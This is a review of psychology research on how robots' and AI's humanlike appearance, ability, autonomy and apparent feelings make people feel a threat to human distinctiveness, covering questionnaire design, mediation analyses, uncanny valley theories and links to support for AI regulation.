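# Perceived threats to human uniqueness and public attitudes toward AI risk regulation

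## What distinctiveness threat is and how it is measured

In psychological research on robots and artificial intelligence (AI), distinctiveness threat is the sense that machines blur the boundary that makes humans a distinct group. The idea comes from research on rivalry between human groups. Psychologists applied it to robots in the 2010s and later to generative AI, partly because many people object to humanlike machines for reasons that have little to do with how well the machines work. Distinctiveness threat matters for public policy as well as design because unease about machines can lead people to support rules on them, and a person who fears injury may want different rules from a person who dislikes seeing humans copied.

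Some such objections come from Japan, where Kamide and colleagues gathered comments from 900 people who had watched videos of robots in everyday situations. The robots included humanoids, which have a roughly human shape but visible machinery, and androids, which are meant to look exactly like a person. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten report in *Blurring human-machine distinctions* that many of the comments expressed a fear that someone would use these robots for evil, or that their presence would threaten human relations and identity.

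Suppose a schoolteacher watches a video of an android leading a class. The teacher may worry about losing the job, or that the machine could injure a pupil or obey no one. Or the teacher may expect none of this and still be troubled that a machine is doing something only people used to do. This last reaction is pure distinctiveness threat, which rarely occurs without the other worries. Ferrari and colleagues cite a survey by Enz and colleagues in which people reacted badly to imagined robots that graded pupils' tests and to robots with citizenship. Any of these worries could explain the reaction to grading. The objection to citizenship looks more like a defense of human status, because a robot citizen takes no one's job and need not hurt anybody.

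### When another group comes too close

The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif attributed hostility between groups to real conflicts of interest. In his field studies at holiday camps, boys turned against former friends once the organizers put them on opposing teams and only one team could win. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) accepted that competition for resources breeds hostility, but they cited experiments in which people discriminated even when they had nothing to compete for.

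In these experiments, researchers divided children or adults into two groups on a trivial pretext, and in one version openly at random. Each participant then used a booklet to award money to pairs of other people, identified only by a code number and a group label. Participants could not pay themselves, and the groups never met and had no history of conflict. People still favored their own group, though many also tried to be fair. When they had to choose between a larger payment for their own group and a larger lead over the other group, they tended to choose the lead.

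According to Tajfel and Turner's social identity theory, part of a person's self-image comes from the groups they belong to. People want that part to be positive, and a group looks good only in comparison with another group, so members look for ways in which their own group is different and better. The comparison has to be relevant, and similarity is one of the things that make it so. Tajfel and Turner therefore expected the pressure to be distinct to grow as the other group became more comparable.

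Later researchers named this prediction reactive distinctiveness: people differentiate their group more strongly when another group seems too similar. The competing prediction, reflective distinctiveness, is that people differentiate more when the groups are already clearly different, because that difference gives each group its meaning. Early evidence was mixed. In an experiment by Turner, 144 male undergraduates worked in threes on a discussion task and then rated their own group's work against another group's. Some faced a similar group (arts students against arts students) and some a dissimilar one. Participants showed more bias against a similar group than a dissimilar one when the experimenters presented the ranking of arts and science students in verbal intelligence as settled. When the experimenters left the ranking open, participants showed no more bias against a similar group, and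 sometimes less. *Defining dimensions of distinctiveness* (1998) proposed that differentiation is strongest at moderate distance, where groups are alike enough to compare and different enough to tell apart.

The best summary of this literature is the meta-analysis *Intergroup distinctiveness and differentiation* (2004), which pooled 60 tests. Overall, the effect of similarity on differentiation was not distinguishable from zero. People who identified strongly with their group differentiated more when the groups were similar (the reactive pattern), while weak identifiers differentiated more when the groups were distinct (the reflective pattern). Behavior toward the other group also followed the reactive pattern, but judgments of the groups followed the reflective one.

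Groups therefore don't always defend themselves when another group comes close. If this result also applies to machines, the reaction should be strongest among people for whom being human is an important group membership. The result is also a reason for some caution about questionnaires, because studies of robots mostly collect ratings, the kind of measure on which the meta-analysis found the reflective pattern. The comparison is loose, though, because calling a robot dangerous is different from rating one's own group as better.

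### From human groups to machines

Tajfel and Turner define a group as individuals who perceive themselves as members of the same category. Robots do not perceive themselves this way, which raises the question of why the theory should apply to them.

Ferrari and colleagues answer that ordinary people spontaneously compare humans with machines when they try to state what is essential to being human. Machines can then serve as a comparison group whether or not they have any sense of belonging to one, and the booklet experiments suggest that a category alone is enough to start the process. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) likewise cites research in which people perceived AI systems as an outgroup, a group to which they do not belong.

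Ferrari and colleagues also compare androids to impostors. In social psychology, an impostor is someone who claims a group identity without meeting the criteria for it, such as a self-described vegetarian who eats meat. Group members treat impostors harshly when they discover them. Warner and colleagues found that gay participants saw a straight person who claimed to be gay as blurring a boundary that mattered to them. An android has not decided to deceive anyone, but on this account the possibility that it could pass for human makes the human category less distinct.

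The parallel has some support, but one result doesn't fit it. If people react this way to defend humans as a group, those who hold humanity in high regard should react more strongly. Ferrari and colleagues measured esteem for humanity in 51 Italian students, and the scores made no difference to any of their findings. Esteem is not quite the same as identification, and the sample was small and almost entirely female, so this result counts only weakly against the theory.

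### Realistic and symbolic threats

Turner had already distinguished competition over resources from competition over standing, and intergroup threat theory makes a similar distinction between fears. *Intergroup Threats* (Stephan and Stephan, 2016) defines a realistic threat as a threat of tangible harm from an outgroup, such as embarrassment, economic loss, physical injury or infectious disease. A symbolic threat is a threat to the group's values, identity or way of life. The schoolteacher's worries about a lost job and an injured pupil concern realistic threats, while the worry about losing human specialness concerns a symbolic one. Classifying the loss of specialness as symbolic is partly a convention, since a review of the field, *Intergroup threat and outgroup attitudes* (2006), listed distinctiveness threat separately from symbolic threat.

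Both terms refer to perceptions, which can be wrong. A German study found that attitudes toward immigrants correlated with the share of immigrants people believed lived around them, not the actual share. A fear of machines is therefore called "realistic" because of its content (jobs, safety, power), whether or not it is justified.

Realistic and symbolic threats can be hard to tell apart by their effects, as an experiment in Georgia illustrates. In *Testing Intergroup Threat Theory*, Makashvili, Vardanashvili and Javakhishvili (2018) gave students a newspaper-style article about the Abirians, an invented people. In the realistic-threat version, the United Nations planned to settle Abirians in Georgia, where they would compete for jobs and might spread hepatitis C. The symbolic-threat version included the same plan but focused on the Abirians' mixed religions and support for same-sex marriage.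 A neutral version mentioned neither threat nor settlement. The students then rated whether they would accept an Abirian as a spouse, a boss or their child's teacher. On a five-point scale of rejection, the average was 3.39 after the realistic threat, 3.47 after the symbolic threat and 2.82 after the neutral article. The two threats did not differ significantly, so the students' hostility alone would not reveal which threat they had read about. Some of the gap from the neutral version may come from the settlement plan itself.

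*Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2022) applied the theory to medical AI and further divided each kind of threat into threats to the individual and threats to the group. In one experiment, 330 people considered a genetic screening report that came either from an AI system alone or from a doctor who used AI. People were less willing to accept the report from AI alone. Privacy worries accounted for about 27% of that difference, the worry that AI would overlook a patient's particular condition for about 12%, and worries about doctors' jobs for about 8%. Symbolic threat to the group did not reliably explain any of it. However, the researchers measured symbolic threat to the group with a single statement, that medical AI will threaten the country's health care system, which has little to do with what it means to be human. The study also uses "uniqueness" to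 mean how one patient differs from other patients, which is unrelated to human uniqueness.

### Agency and experience

What counts as "too similar" depends on which human qualities people consider, such as appearance or mental capacities. The standard framework for how people perceive minds comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which analyzed 2,399 online surveys. Respondents compared 13 characters two at a time, including an infant, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as the ability to feel pain, or one personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more.

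The 18 capacities fell into two clusters. Experience covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and other feelings, and it accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. Agency covers self-control, memory, planning, thought and moral judgment, and it accounted for 8%. The two don't always go together, since respondents credited God with much agency and little experience. Respondents thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82), and they found it more painful to harm characters with more experience (0.85). Other researchers have found one dimension or three, as Pauketat and colleagues note, but most work on robots uses these two.

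A machine can come close to humans in agency, like a system that plans its own work but feels nothing, or in experience, like a companion program that seems to feel but can do little. Only agency bears directly on safety, because a machine that sets its own goals can do things its owners did not intend. People's reactions to machine agency may therefore mix distinctiveness threat with an ordinary judgment about risk, and an experimenter who varies agency changes both at once.

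### What the questionnaires ask

Ferrari and colleagues measured distinctiveness threat by asking participants to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with three statements adapted from Warner's study of impostors. One statement appears in the table below. Another is that "the differences between machines and humans have become increasingly flimsy", and in the third the participant wonders what those differences are. None of the three mentions danger. The study used a separate scale, with items from Kamide and colleagues, to measure perceived damage to humans and their identity.

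| Scale | Item | Worry that the wording names |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness threat (Ferrari and colleagues) | "This type of robot blurs the boundaries between human beings and machines" | The boundary |
| Damage to humans (Ferrari and colleagues) | "The robot seems to lessen the value of human existence" | Human worth |
| Damage to humans | "I get the feeling that the robot could damage relations between people" | Social harm |
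| Damage to humans | "The robot could easily be used for evil" | Misuse |
| Damage to humans | "I think the robot will soon control humans" | Loss of control |
| Realistic group threat (Zhou and colleagues) | "AI medical care replaced the original job opportunities of doctors" | Jobs |
| Perceived harm (Pauketat and colleagues) | "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people" | Harm of any kind |
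| AI caution (Pauketat and colleagues) | "I support a global ban on the development of AI-enhanced humans" | A policy |

The damage scale is harder to interpret because it combines different fears. It averages items on misuse and loss of control, which AI safety researchers discuss without reference to human identity, with a statement about the worth of human existence. A high score may mean that a person feels diminished, expects a takeover, or both. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge the mixture but defend the scale by reporting that the different fears were highly correlated and that each item showed a similar pattern. This is only partly reassuring, because the fears may really occur together, but the results could also reflect people who dislike a robot agreeing with every negative item. Makashvili and colleagues raise the same doubt about older questionnaires on race, where items meant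 to measure threat may simply measure existing prejudice.

The scale for humanlike appearance also overlaps with the other measures, because one of its items, "I think the robot looks too much like a human", already expresses a complaint. The statement about the value of human existence is close in meaning to the distinctiveness items. Some of the correlation between appearance, blurred boundaries and damage must come from this shared wording, though it is hard to say how much.

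The distinctiveness scale is also more consistent for some types of robot than for others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of items go together (1 is the maximum), was 0.83 for androids, 0.62 for humanoids and only 0.36 for mechanical robots. Ferrari and colleagues had already dropped a fourth item to improve consistency. The scale seems to capture a coherent reaction mainly when people see a robot as blurring the line between humans and machines.

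Other questionnaires separate these worries more clearly. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has one group of questions on loss of control, including whether "humans may no longer be able to turn them off", and another on the replacement of human workers. Pauketat and colleagues score perceived harm separately from support for policy, but their sample policy item concerns AI-enhanced humans, who would by definition blur the boundary of what counts as human. Their policy scale also measures support for bans, which a person can reject while wanting strict oversight.

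The titles of papers and the names of scales don't reliably show whether they measure distinctiveness threat. In *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat*, "perceived AI threat" means expected harm to a student's own opportunities, career and status. The Belief in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale, which appears in *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025), measures a lasting belief that humans are special, which a person can hold without feeling that machines threaten human uniqueness.

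### From a machine's features to a policy opinion

Together, these ideas form a causal chain. A feature of a machine, such as a human face or an ability to set goals, makes the boundary between humans and machines seem blurred, which makes the machine seem dangerous. People respond with fear, a new account of what makes humans special, or a low opinion of what the machine can do. That response then shapes what they want governments to do about AI.

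Each link needs its own evidence, because any of them can fail while the others hold. A person may find that an android blurs the boundary between humans and machines and be delighted by it. Another may think AI is dangerous but oppose regulation because they distrust the government. A translator who has lost work to AI may want it restricted without ever thinking about human uniqueness.

The first link is the easiest to test. Researchers randomly assign people to see different machines and compare their answers, so a difference between the groups comes from the machines. The link from blurred boundary to danger is harder to test because researchers cannot assign a feeling directly, so they usually use mediation analysis. They check whether the machine's feature predicts the feeling of blurring, whether that feeling predicts perceived danger when the feature is held constant, and whether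 the feature's own effect on perceived danger shrinks once the feeling is accounted for. This pattern fits the chain, but it may also fit the reverse order, in which people first judge the machine dangerous and then justify that judgment by agreeing that it blurs a boundary. The order of the questions can make the two harder to tell apart. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* treats one study's result as a correlation because participants answered the items on threat to human uniqueness only after stating whether they would work with the AI.

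For the last link, the wording of the policy question matters as much as the study design. Safety testing addresses the fear that machines will do harm, but not the objection that a machine resembles a person at all. Someone with that objection might be content with a label, a visibly mechanical face, or a ban on androids. Both kinds of respondent will answer "yes" if they are asked only whether AI should be regulated.

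## How humanlike appearance makes machines seem dangerous

Two teams of psychologists have tested the first links in this chain by showing people photographs of robots and asking how much harm the robots might do. In all five experiments, people rated androids the most harmful and mechanical robots the least, but the evidence for why is weaker.

### Five experiments with photographs

In the first experiment by Ferrari and colleagues, 182 Italians each saw photographs of one robot. Some saw a mechanical robot, such as a snake-like machine or the four-legged explorer Toshiba built for the Fukushima nuclear plant, and others saw a humanoid or an android. Androids averaged 3.23 on the seven-point damage scale, humanoids 2.62 and mechanical robots 2.19, though the difference between humanoids and mechanical robots fell just short of statistical significance.

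In this experiment, the researchers asked whether the robots seemed able to feel things like pain and joy, and whether traits such as "ambitious" and "impulsive" described them. They did not ask about the boundary between humans and machines. Androids scored somewhat higher than the other robots on both measures. How human the robot looked predicted perceived damage, but neither measure did once the researchers held the type of robot constant.

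The second experiment added the questions about blurred boundaries, and each of the 51 students rated all three types of robot. Androids averaged 4.47 for blurring the boundary, humanoids 2.72 and mechanical robots 1.73, and perceived damage followed the same order. After the researchers accounted for blurring, robot type still predicted perceived damage, but less strongly, so blurring explained at most part of the difference.

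In *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020) repeated the second experiment three times with Dutch university students, using new photographs the third time. The table gives the average perceived damage in all five experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Mechanical | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari and colleagues, Study 1 | 182 | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Ferrari and colleagues, Study 2 | 51 | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |
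| Müller and colleagues, Study 1 | 55 | 2.02 | 2.56 | 4.12 |
| Müller and colleagues, Study 2 | 60 | 1.97 | 2.60 | 4.03 |
| Müller and colleagues, Study 3 | 67 | 2.11 | 2.60 | 4.57 |

The order is the same every time, but the scores are not high. In the Italian studies a 4 meant "neither agree nor disagree", so the typical participant disagreed that mechanical robots and humanoids were harmful and was close to neutral about androids. The average was clearly above neutral only in the last experiment.

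The gap between androids and mechanical robots was smallest, at about one point, in the only experiment where each person saw just one robot. When people rated all three types, the gap ranged from 1.4 to 2.5 points. Seeing the types together makes the contrast obvious and may also reveal what the researchers are looking for. People rarely see different types of robots side by side, so the one-point gap is probably the better guide to everyday reactions.

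Women made up most of the sample in the four student experiments. This may have raised the scores somewhat, because women in the first Italian experiment saw more potential damage than men (2.91 against 2.44). The imbalance is unlikely to explain the order, since that experiment had almost equal numbers of men and women. Ferrari and colleagues also report that Kamide's Japanese respondents found androids more threatening than humanoids.

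### Whether perceived minds explain the pattern

An android may seem dangerous because it looks human or because people assume that something with a human face also has a mind. To examine this, Müller and colleagues asked participants in their second and third experiments how capable each robot seemed of agency (such as thought and self-control) and experience (such as anger and joy).

Students credited androids with more experience and agency, but this explained little of the blurring. In the third experiment, androids scored 3.68 points higher than mechanical robots for blurring the boundary between humans and machines. Ratings of humanlike appearance statistically accounted for all of that difference, while perceived experience accounted for about a quarter and perceived agency for about a seventh. The researchers tested each explanation separately, so the shares do not add up to 100%.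 In the second experiment, only one of six tests showed any role for perceived minds, and Müller and colleagues accept that this result could be due to chance.

In the third experiment, students thought the mechanical robots had more agency than the humanoids (3.44 versus 2.99), yet they rated the humanoids as more damaging. This also counts against agency as the main explanation.

Minds may still matter despite these results. Müller and colleagues point out that students looking at a still photograph may not have believed that the robot could think or feel at all. Photographs are therefore a much better test of appearance than of other factors.

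### A mediation analysis, step by step

The argument that androids seem harmful *because* they blur the boundary between humans and machines depends on mediation analysis. Müller and colleagues published enough figures for readers to follow one such analysis from start to finish. It compares androids with mechanical robots in their first experiment.

1. Students rated androids 2.098 points higher than mechanical robots for damage. This is the total effect, the difference that needs explaining.
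2. They rated androids 3.863 points higher for blurring the boundary.
3. Some students saw a large difference in blurring between the two types and others a smaller one. For each extra point of difference in blurring, the difference in damage was larger by about 0.55 points. (The paper does not print this slope, but it follows from the other figures.)
4. Multiplying 3.863 by the slope gives 2.108. This is the indirect effect, the part of the difference in damage that goes together with blurring.
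5. Subtracting 2.108 from 2.098 leaves −0.010. This is the direct effect, the part that blurring does not account for.

On these figures, blurring accounts for the whole difference, which Müller and colleagues call full mediation, though the estimate is less certain than that term suggests. The 99% confidence interval for the direct effect runs from −1.38 to 1.36, so androids could still seem up to 1.36 points more damaging for reasons unrelated to blurring, which is about two-thirds of the total difference.

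The direct effect estimates how differently a student would rate the two robots for damage if that student thought they blurred the boundary equally. Few students can have thought so, since the average difference in blurring was almost four points. The estimate therefore relies on extrapolation, which is partly why the interval is wide.

Even a precise estimate would not show that blurring causes fear, because the slope in step 3 comes from comparing students who differed in many other ways. A student who finds an android's face repellent might strongly agree both that it blurs the boundary between humans and machines and that it could damage relations between people. Another student who finds the face charming might disagree with both. Their answers would produce the same slope even if neither of them cared about human distinctiveness.

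The reverse order is also possible. An analysis with damage as the intermediate step would have shown an indirect effect too, because both calculations depend on the same correlation between the two ratings.

An experiment could avoid these problems by varying how much the same robot blurs the boundary between humans and machines. Ferrari and colleagues suggest giving an android a visible mark, such as a tattoo or distinctive clothing, so that nobody mistakes it for a person. If the marked android seemed less harmful than an identical unmarked one, the case for distinctiveness threat would be much stronger. However, they also note that people may dislike the mixture of human and mechanical features itself, which a mark would not remove.

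### Rival explanations

The best-known account of unease with humanlike machines is the uncanny valley. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people feel more affinity for a robot as it becomes more humanlike, until it seems almost but not quite human. Affinity then drops sharply and recovers only when the robot is indistinguishable from a healthy person. On a graph, the drop and recovery look like a valley.

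Mori based the graph on personal experience, and later evidence supports only parts of it. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, pooled 247 results from 72 studies and found a large effect of about one standard deviation. Those studies used many kinds of image, including distorted faces and computer-generated blends. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis limited to actual robots, found that liking rose as human likeness increased from low to medium. It included too few highly humanlike robots to show whether liking then fell.

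In the photograph experiments, humanoids seemed slightly more harmful than mechanical robots, even though people tend to like humanoids more. A person can apparently find a humanoid appealing and still worry about it a little more than about a mechanical one, which is easier to explain if the worry concerns resemblance to humans.

Researchers disagree about what causes the uncanny valley. One proposal is that a human face leads the brain to expect human skin, eyes and movement, and an android fails to match some of those expectations. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015) found inconsistent evidence overall but some support for a version of this idea, in which mismatched human and artificial features cause the unease. Jerky movement can't explain why androids seemed harmful in still photographs, but lifeless eyes or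 waxy skin could.

Diel and MacDorman (2021) showed in *Creepy cats and strange high houses* that visual errors can make an image eerie even when it doesn't show a person. They turned the eyes and mouths upside down in photographs of people and cats, and did the same to doors and windows in photographs of houses. On a 100-point scale, this raised eeriness by 49 points for people, 31 for cats and 13 for houses. A house with upside-down windows does not threaten anyone's sense of being human, so some of the unease must come from how people process familiar shapes. The much larger effect for human faces could partly reflect such a threat, but greater familiarity with faces could also explain it.

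Another proposal is that people dislike things they find hard to categorize. This is close to distinctiveness threat, since both involve the line between humans and machines. The difference is that one concerns confusion about a particular object and the other concerns what the object means for humans as a group. The evidence on categorizing is divided:

- Kawabe, Sasaki and colleagues (2016), in *When categorization-based stranger avoidance explains the uncanny valley*, defend a version in which people avoid things they cannot place, much as they avoid strangers.
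- *Understanding the Uncanny* links aversion both to ambiguity about category and to unusual features.
- Diel and MacDorman found that difficulty of categorizing predicted only three of their nine results, the fewest of any theory they scored this way. They did not test threat to human identity.
- *Persistence of the uncanny valley* cites two studies in which people reacted positively to ambiguous faces near the human end of the scale.

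Confusion also seems an unlikely explanation for the photograph experiments, because the participants knew they were rating robots.

A simpler possible explanation, which needs no theory of perception, is that some participants were making a sensible judgment about misuse. One item on the damage scale was about whether someone could use the robot for evil, with "to fool" as an example, and a robot that passes for a person is more useful for fooling people than a mechanical snake is. This cannot be the full explanation if, as Ferrari and colleagues report, the other items showed a similar pattern.

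A perfect android would help to separate these accounts. It would have no visual errors, and people who had been told what it was would know its category. Mori's graph implies that affinity for it would recover. If distinctiveness threat is the cause, however, it should be the most disturbing android, because nothing visible would distinguish it from a human. Researchers can approximate this test by showing all participants the same photograph of a real person and telling half of them that it shows a robot. Any difference in perceived harm would then come from what participants believed. Researchers would still need to separate worry about deception from worry about human distinctiveness, perhaps by describing a robot that always tells people it is a robot.

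### People who believe humans are unique

If androids are disturbing because they threaten human distinctiveness, they should most disturb people who draw a sharp line between humans and machines. *Individual differences predict sensitivity to the uncanny valley* (MacDorman and Entezari, 2015) tested this with nearly 500 American students. The students answered questionnaires about their beliefs and personality, including 11 items such as "Human beings are fundamentally different from robots". They then rated videos of three androids, one of which told its creator how much it would miss him.

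Students who believed more strongly in human uniqueness found the androids eerier (a correlation of 0.28) and colder (0.37). (Müller and colleagues reverse this result, linking eeriness to seeing humans and robots as similar.) When MacDorman and Entezari took other traits into account, only the link with coldness remained statistically significant. Eeriness was more closely related to discomfort with reminders of the body's frailty, such as corpses and glass eyes.

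This fits distinctiveness threat only in part. Belief in human uniqueness seems to make people less warm toward androids, but the creepy feeling appears to have other sources. The design improves on the photograph experiments in one way, because the students stated their beliefs before they saw any robots. However, MacDorman and Entezari suggest those beliefs may reflect a general preference for things to be black and white, and *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley* found in one of two experiments that people who dislike a lack of structure had a stronger uncanny valley reaction. Such people might dislike anything that falls between two categories, whether or not one of them is "human". Burleigh (2015), in *A challenge to the study of individual differences in uncanny valley sensitivity*, adds that group averages can hide very different individual reactions.

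### From photographs to text and voice

Most people now meet AI as text or a voice, with no face or body. Deyu Yan's six studies in *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* allow a rough comparison between humanlike wording and humanlike looks. The 1,128 Chinese participants rated how willing they would be to work with an AI teammate.

Two of the studies varied only the text. In one, an AI that would help evaluate employees either had a human name and wrote in the first person, or had a technical label and was called "an algorithm". The humanlike version seemed warmer, but people were no more willing to work with it. In the other, people were more willing to work with a "partner" named Archie than with a "tool" labeled HAP (4.37 versus 3.92 on a seven-point scale). Three other studies asked people to imagine a more or less humanlike AI,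 and people were again more willing to work with the more humanlike one. In at least two of these, though, the instructions also made the humanlike AI more capable and adaptable, which may be why people preferred it.

In the sixth study, which used photographs of robots, the advantage disappeared. People thought the more humanlike robots were less competent, and willingness did not differ reliably overall (3.90 for the more humanlike robots and 4.15 for the others). Among people who felt a high threat to human uniqueness, willingness was about 0.7 points lower for the more humanlike robots, while those who reported low threat showed no reliable difference.

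That looks like distinctiveness threat, but Yan treats it only as a correlation because the threat questions came last. An unsettling picture may have made people more concerned about human uniqueness, or people who had just rejected the robot may have been more willing to agree with criticisms of it. The pictures also differed in other ways, such as how familiar the robots looked and what they seemed built to do.

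The two text studies did not measure threat, and their cues were mild, so they do not show that humanlike text is less threatening than humanlike bodies. In the first study, the human name and first-person language raised ratings of humanlikeness only from 4.20 to 4.59 out of 7. A chatbot that jokes, remembers a user's birthday and says it is lonely gives much stronger cues. The meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues covers experiments with distorted human voices or a human voice paired with an artificial face, but these concern the uncanny valley, and a voice can be eerie without seeming to threaten what makes humans distinct.

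People's reactions to photographs of an android may not predict how they react to it in person. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study in which 24 people met an android in person, and 45 of their 70 comments included something positive.

Whether the results apply to chatbots and voice assistants depends on why androids frighten people. If people fear machines that imitate the human body, a chatbot should provoke little of the same fear. But if they fear mistaking a machine for a person, text could frighten them more, because it lacks the skin and eyes that can reveal an android as a machine.

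## How ability, autonomy and apparent feelings add to the threat

A chatbot can outperform people, act without instructions and seem to have feelings, even though it has no face. Psychologists have studied all three as possible sources of threat, mostly in robots. Ability and autonomy can also make a machine more dangerous, so people's reactions to them may reflect both distinctiveness threat and sensible judgments about risk.

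### Ability and appearance together

The photograph experiments gave participants no information about what the robots could do. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) included this information in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style film in which robots cleaned, drove and looked after elderly people. Each film included an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes that replicates its own engineer, or NAO, a humanoid that is clearly not a person. In half of the films, the robot and the narrator said that new robots could beat humans at weight-lifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the other half, they said only that robots could do these things.

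Participants then rated how much robots in general threaten jobs, resources and safety (realistic threat). They also completed an "identity threat" scale, which is close to a measure of distinctiveness threat and includes items such as whether advances in robotics are "threatening to human uniqueness". Finally, they read about a US government robotics program and rated their support for it and for spending tax money on robotics research.

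| Film | Realistic threat (1–7) | Identity threat (1–7) | Support for research (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, robots outperform humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Humanoid, robots outperform humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Android, no comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Humanoid, no comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

The android raised both kinds of threat only when the film also described robots as outperforming humans. In those films, each threat was about half a standard deviation higher for the android than for the humanoid. This interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another, was statistically significant for all three outcomes but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in each.

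Support for research followed the same pattern in reverse. The android lowered support by 0.73 points when robots outperformed humans and raised it by the same amount when the film made no comparison, so appearance made no difference on average. Neither difference is strong evidence on its own, since the first was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance and the second just missed it.

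The claim that robots outperform humans had no effect by itself, which surprised the researchers. Realistic threat was slightly lower for the humanoid that outperforms humans (4.25) than for the one that only does the same tasks (4.49), though the difference was not reliable. If people were judging only what robots might do to their jobs, the more capable humanoid should have worried them more. Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that when an android outperforms people, neither looks nor ability separates humans from machines any longer. A capable humanoid, by contrast, may still look like a useful tool under human control.

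Viewers may also have doubted that NAO, which looks rather childlike, could beat anyone at weight-lifting. In a pilot study, 85 people thought the two robots were equally capable of the tasks, but they were not asked whether either robot could outperform a human.

These results also limit what the photograph experiments can show. When the film made no comparison with humans, the android was no more threatening than the humanoid. One reason may be that the two robots did not seem very different, since pilot participants rated the android only about one point more humanlike on a seven-point scale. Another is that the questions were about robots in general, not the one in the film. A person can find one android disturbing without changing their opinion of robots as a whole, and the general opinion is more likely to affect policy.

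### Autonomy and control

Three members of the same team then studied autonomy. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They presented the robots to some participants as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots reported more realistic threat and more identity threat. They also had more negative attitudes toward robots and opposed robotics research more strongly.

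The description of the autonomous robots combines acting independently with being able to disregard commands. A robot can be autonomous and still obey, like a robot vacuum cleaner that chooses its own route but stops when its owner presses a button. The experiment therefore can't show that people object to autonomy in an obedient machine. Participants also had good reason to worry about the safety of robots that might not stop when told to, so the increase in realistic threat is not a sign of prejudice.

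The increase in identity threat is harder to explain as a judgment about safety, because a machine can be dangerous without resembling a person. Refusing an order may make a robot seem humanlike, since people associate refusal with having a will of one's own. The increase may also reflect the general negativity that complicates the damage scale. In the film experiment, people who reported one kind of threat tended to report the other (a correlation of 0.65).

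Złotowski and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, in which both realistic threat and identity threat accounted for the negative attitudes and the opposition to research, but realistic threat was often the stronger mediator. Similarly, in the film experiment, support for research correlated more strongly with realistic threat (−0.45) than with identity threat (−0.30). Neither result proves that the threats caused the opposition.

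In a laboratory study by Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019), *Stay back, clever thing!*, 125 people interacted with a virtual reality character that they believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. The researchers distinguished worry about immediate physical safety from the more abstract worry about human uniqueness, and they expected both to make people feel threatened. Participants' sense of control over the situation and their attitudes about human uniqueness each predicted how threatened they felt. Those who felt more threatened were more averse to the system.

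This suggests that fear of losing control and concern for human uniqueness both contribute to unease with autonomous machines. An off switch might ease only the fear of losing control. The evidence is correlational, however, and because every participant believed the system was autonomous, the study can't show whether a less autonomous one would have seemed less threatening.

### Machines that seem to feel

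People can also find a machine disturbing because of the mind it seems to have. In *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits*, Stein and MacDorman (2024) use the term "uncanny valley of mind" for aversion to machines that behave, think or feel too much like humans. One explanation they give is that these machines threaten human distinctiveness, because many people think emotion, empathy and creativity set humans apart.

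The term comes from Stein and Ohler (2017), in *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*. As ZME Science describes the experiment, 92 people watched a short, emotional conversation between a male and a female character in a virtual plaza. The researchers told some participants that humans controlled the characters and others that a computer did. They also varied whether the characters supposedly followed a script or acted on their own. The conversation was eeriest to people who believed the characters were computers acting on their own.

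Participants saw the same scene, so imperfect skin or lifeless eyes can't explain the difference. That makes this a better test of beliefs about minds than the photograph experiments, although each of the four versions had only about 23 people.

*The uncanny of mind in a machine* (Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, 2020) examined feeling and thinking separately. In online experiments, people read descriptions of a new generation of robots. They found a robot that could feel eerier than one that could plan ahead and control itself, and the planning robot eerier than one that was merely a tool. In a later comparison, the feeling robot and the tool differed by about one standard deviation, a large difference.

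Readers found the robot that feels pain or joy eerier than the one that makes plans. A judgment about safety would probably reverse that order, since a robot that makes plans can do more damage. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* offers an explanation that fits distinctiveness threat. People expect machines to compute and plan, but they regard the ability to feel as a defining feature of humanity. Eeriness is not the same as perceived danger, however, and some readers may have thought that a robot with feelings could lose its temper.

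Several other results complicate this account:

- The effect was weaker when Appel and colleagues described the robot as working in nursing. People may accept apparent feelings more easily where they expect care and sympathy.
- Grundke (2023), in *Head and Heart*, a dissertation on reactions to robots with advanced minds, found that robots able to read people's thoughts were eerier than robots able to read their emotions. Humans read each other's emotions all the time but cannot read thoughts, so resemblance to humans can't explain this result. Loss of privacy might.
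- In another pair of experiments in the dissertation, people watched videos of a human harming a robot. Aversion came from the robot's apparent incompetence and failure, while its mental abilities did not have the effect Grundke had predicted.
- *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) points out that current robots really do lack some human abilities. Unease at a robot that looks as if it should have feelings may therefore partly reflect a correct inference that it has none.

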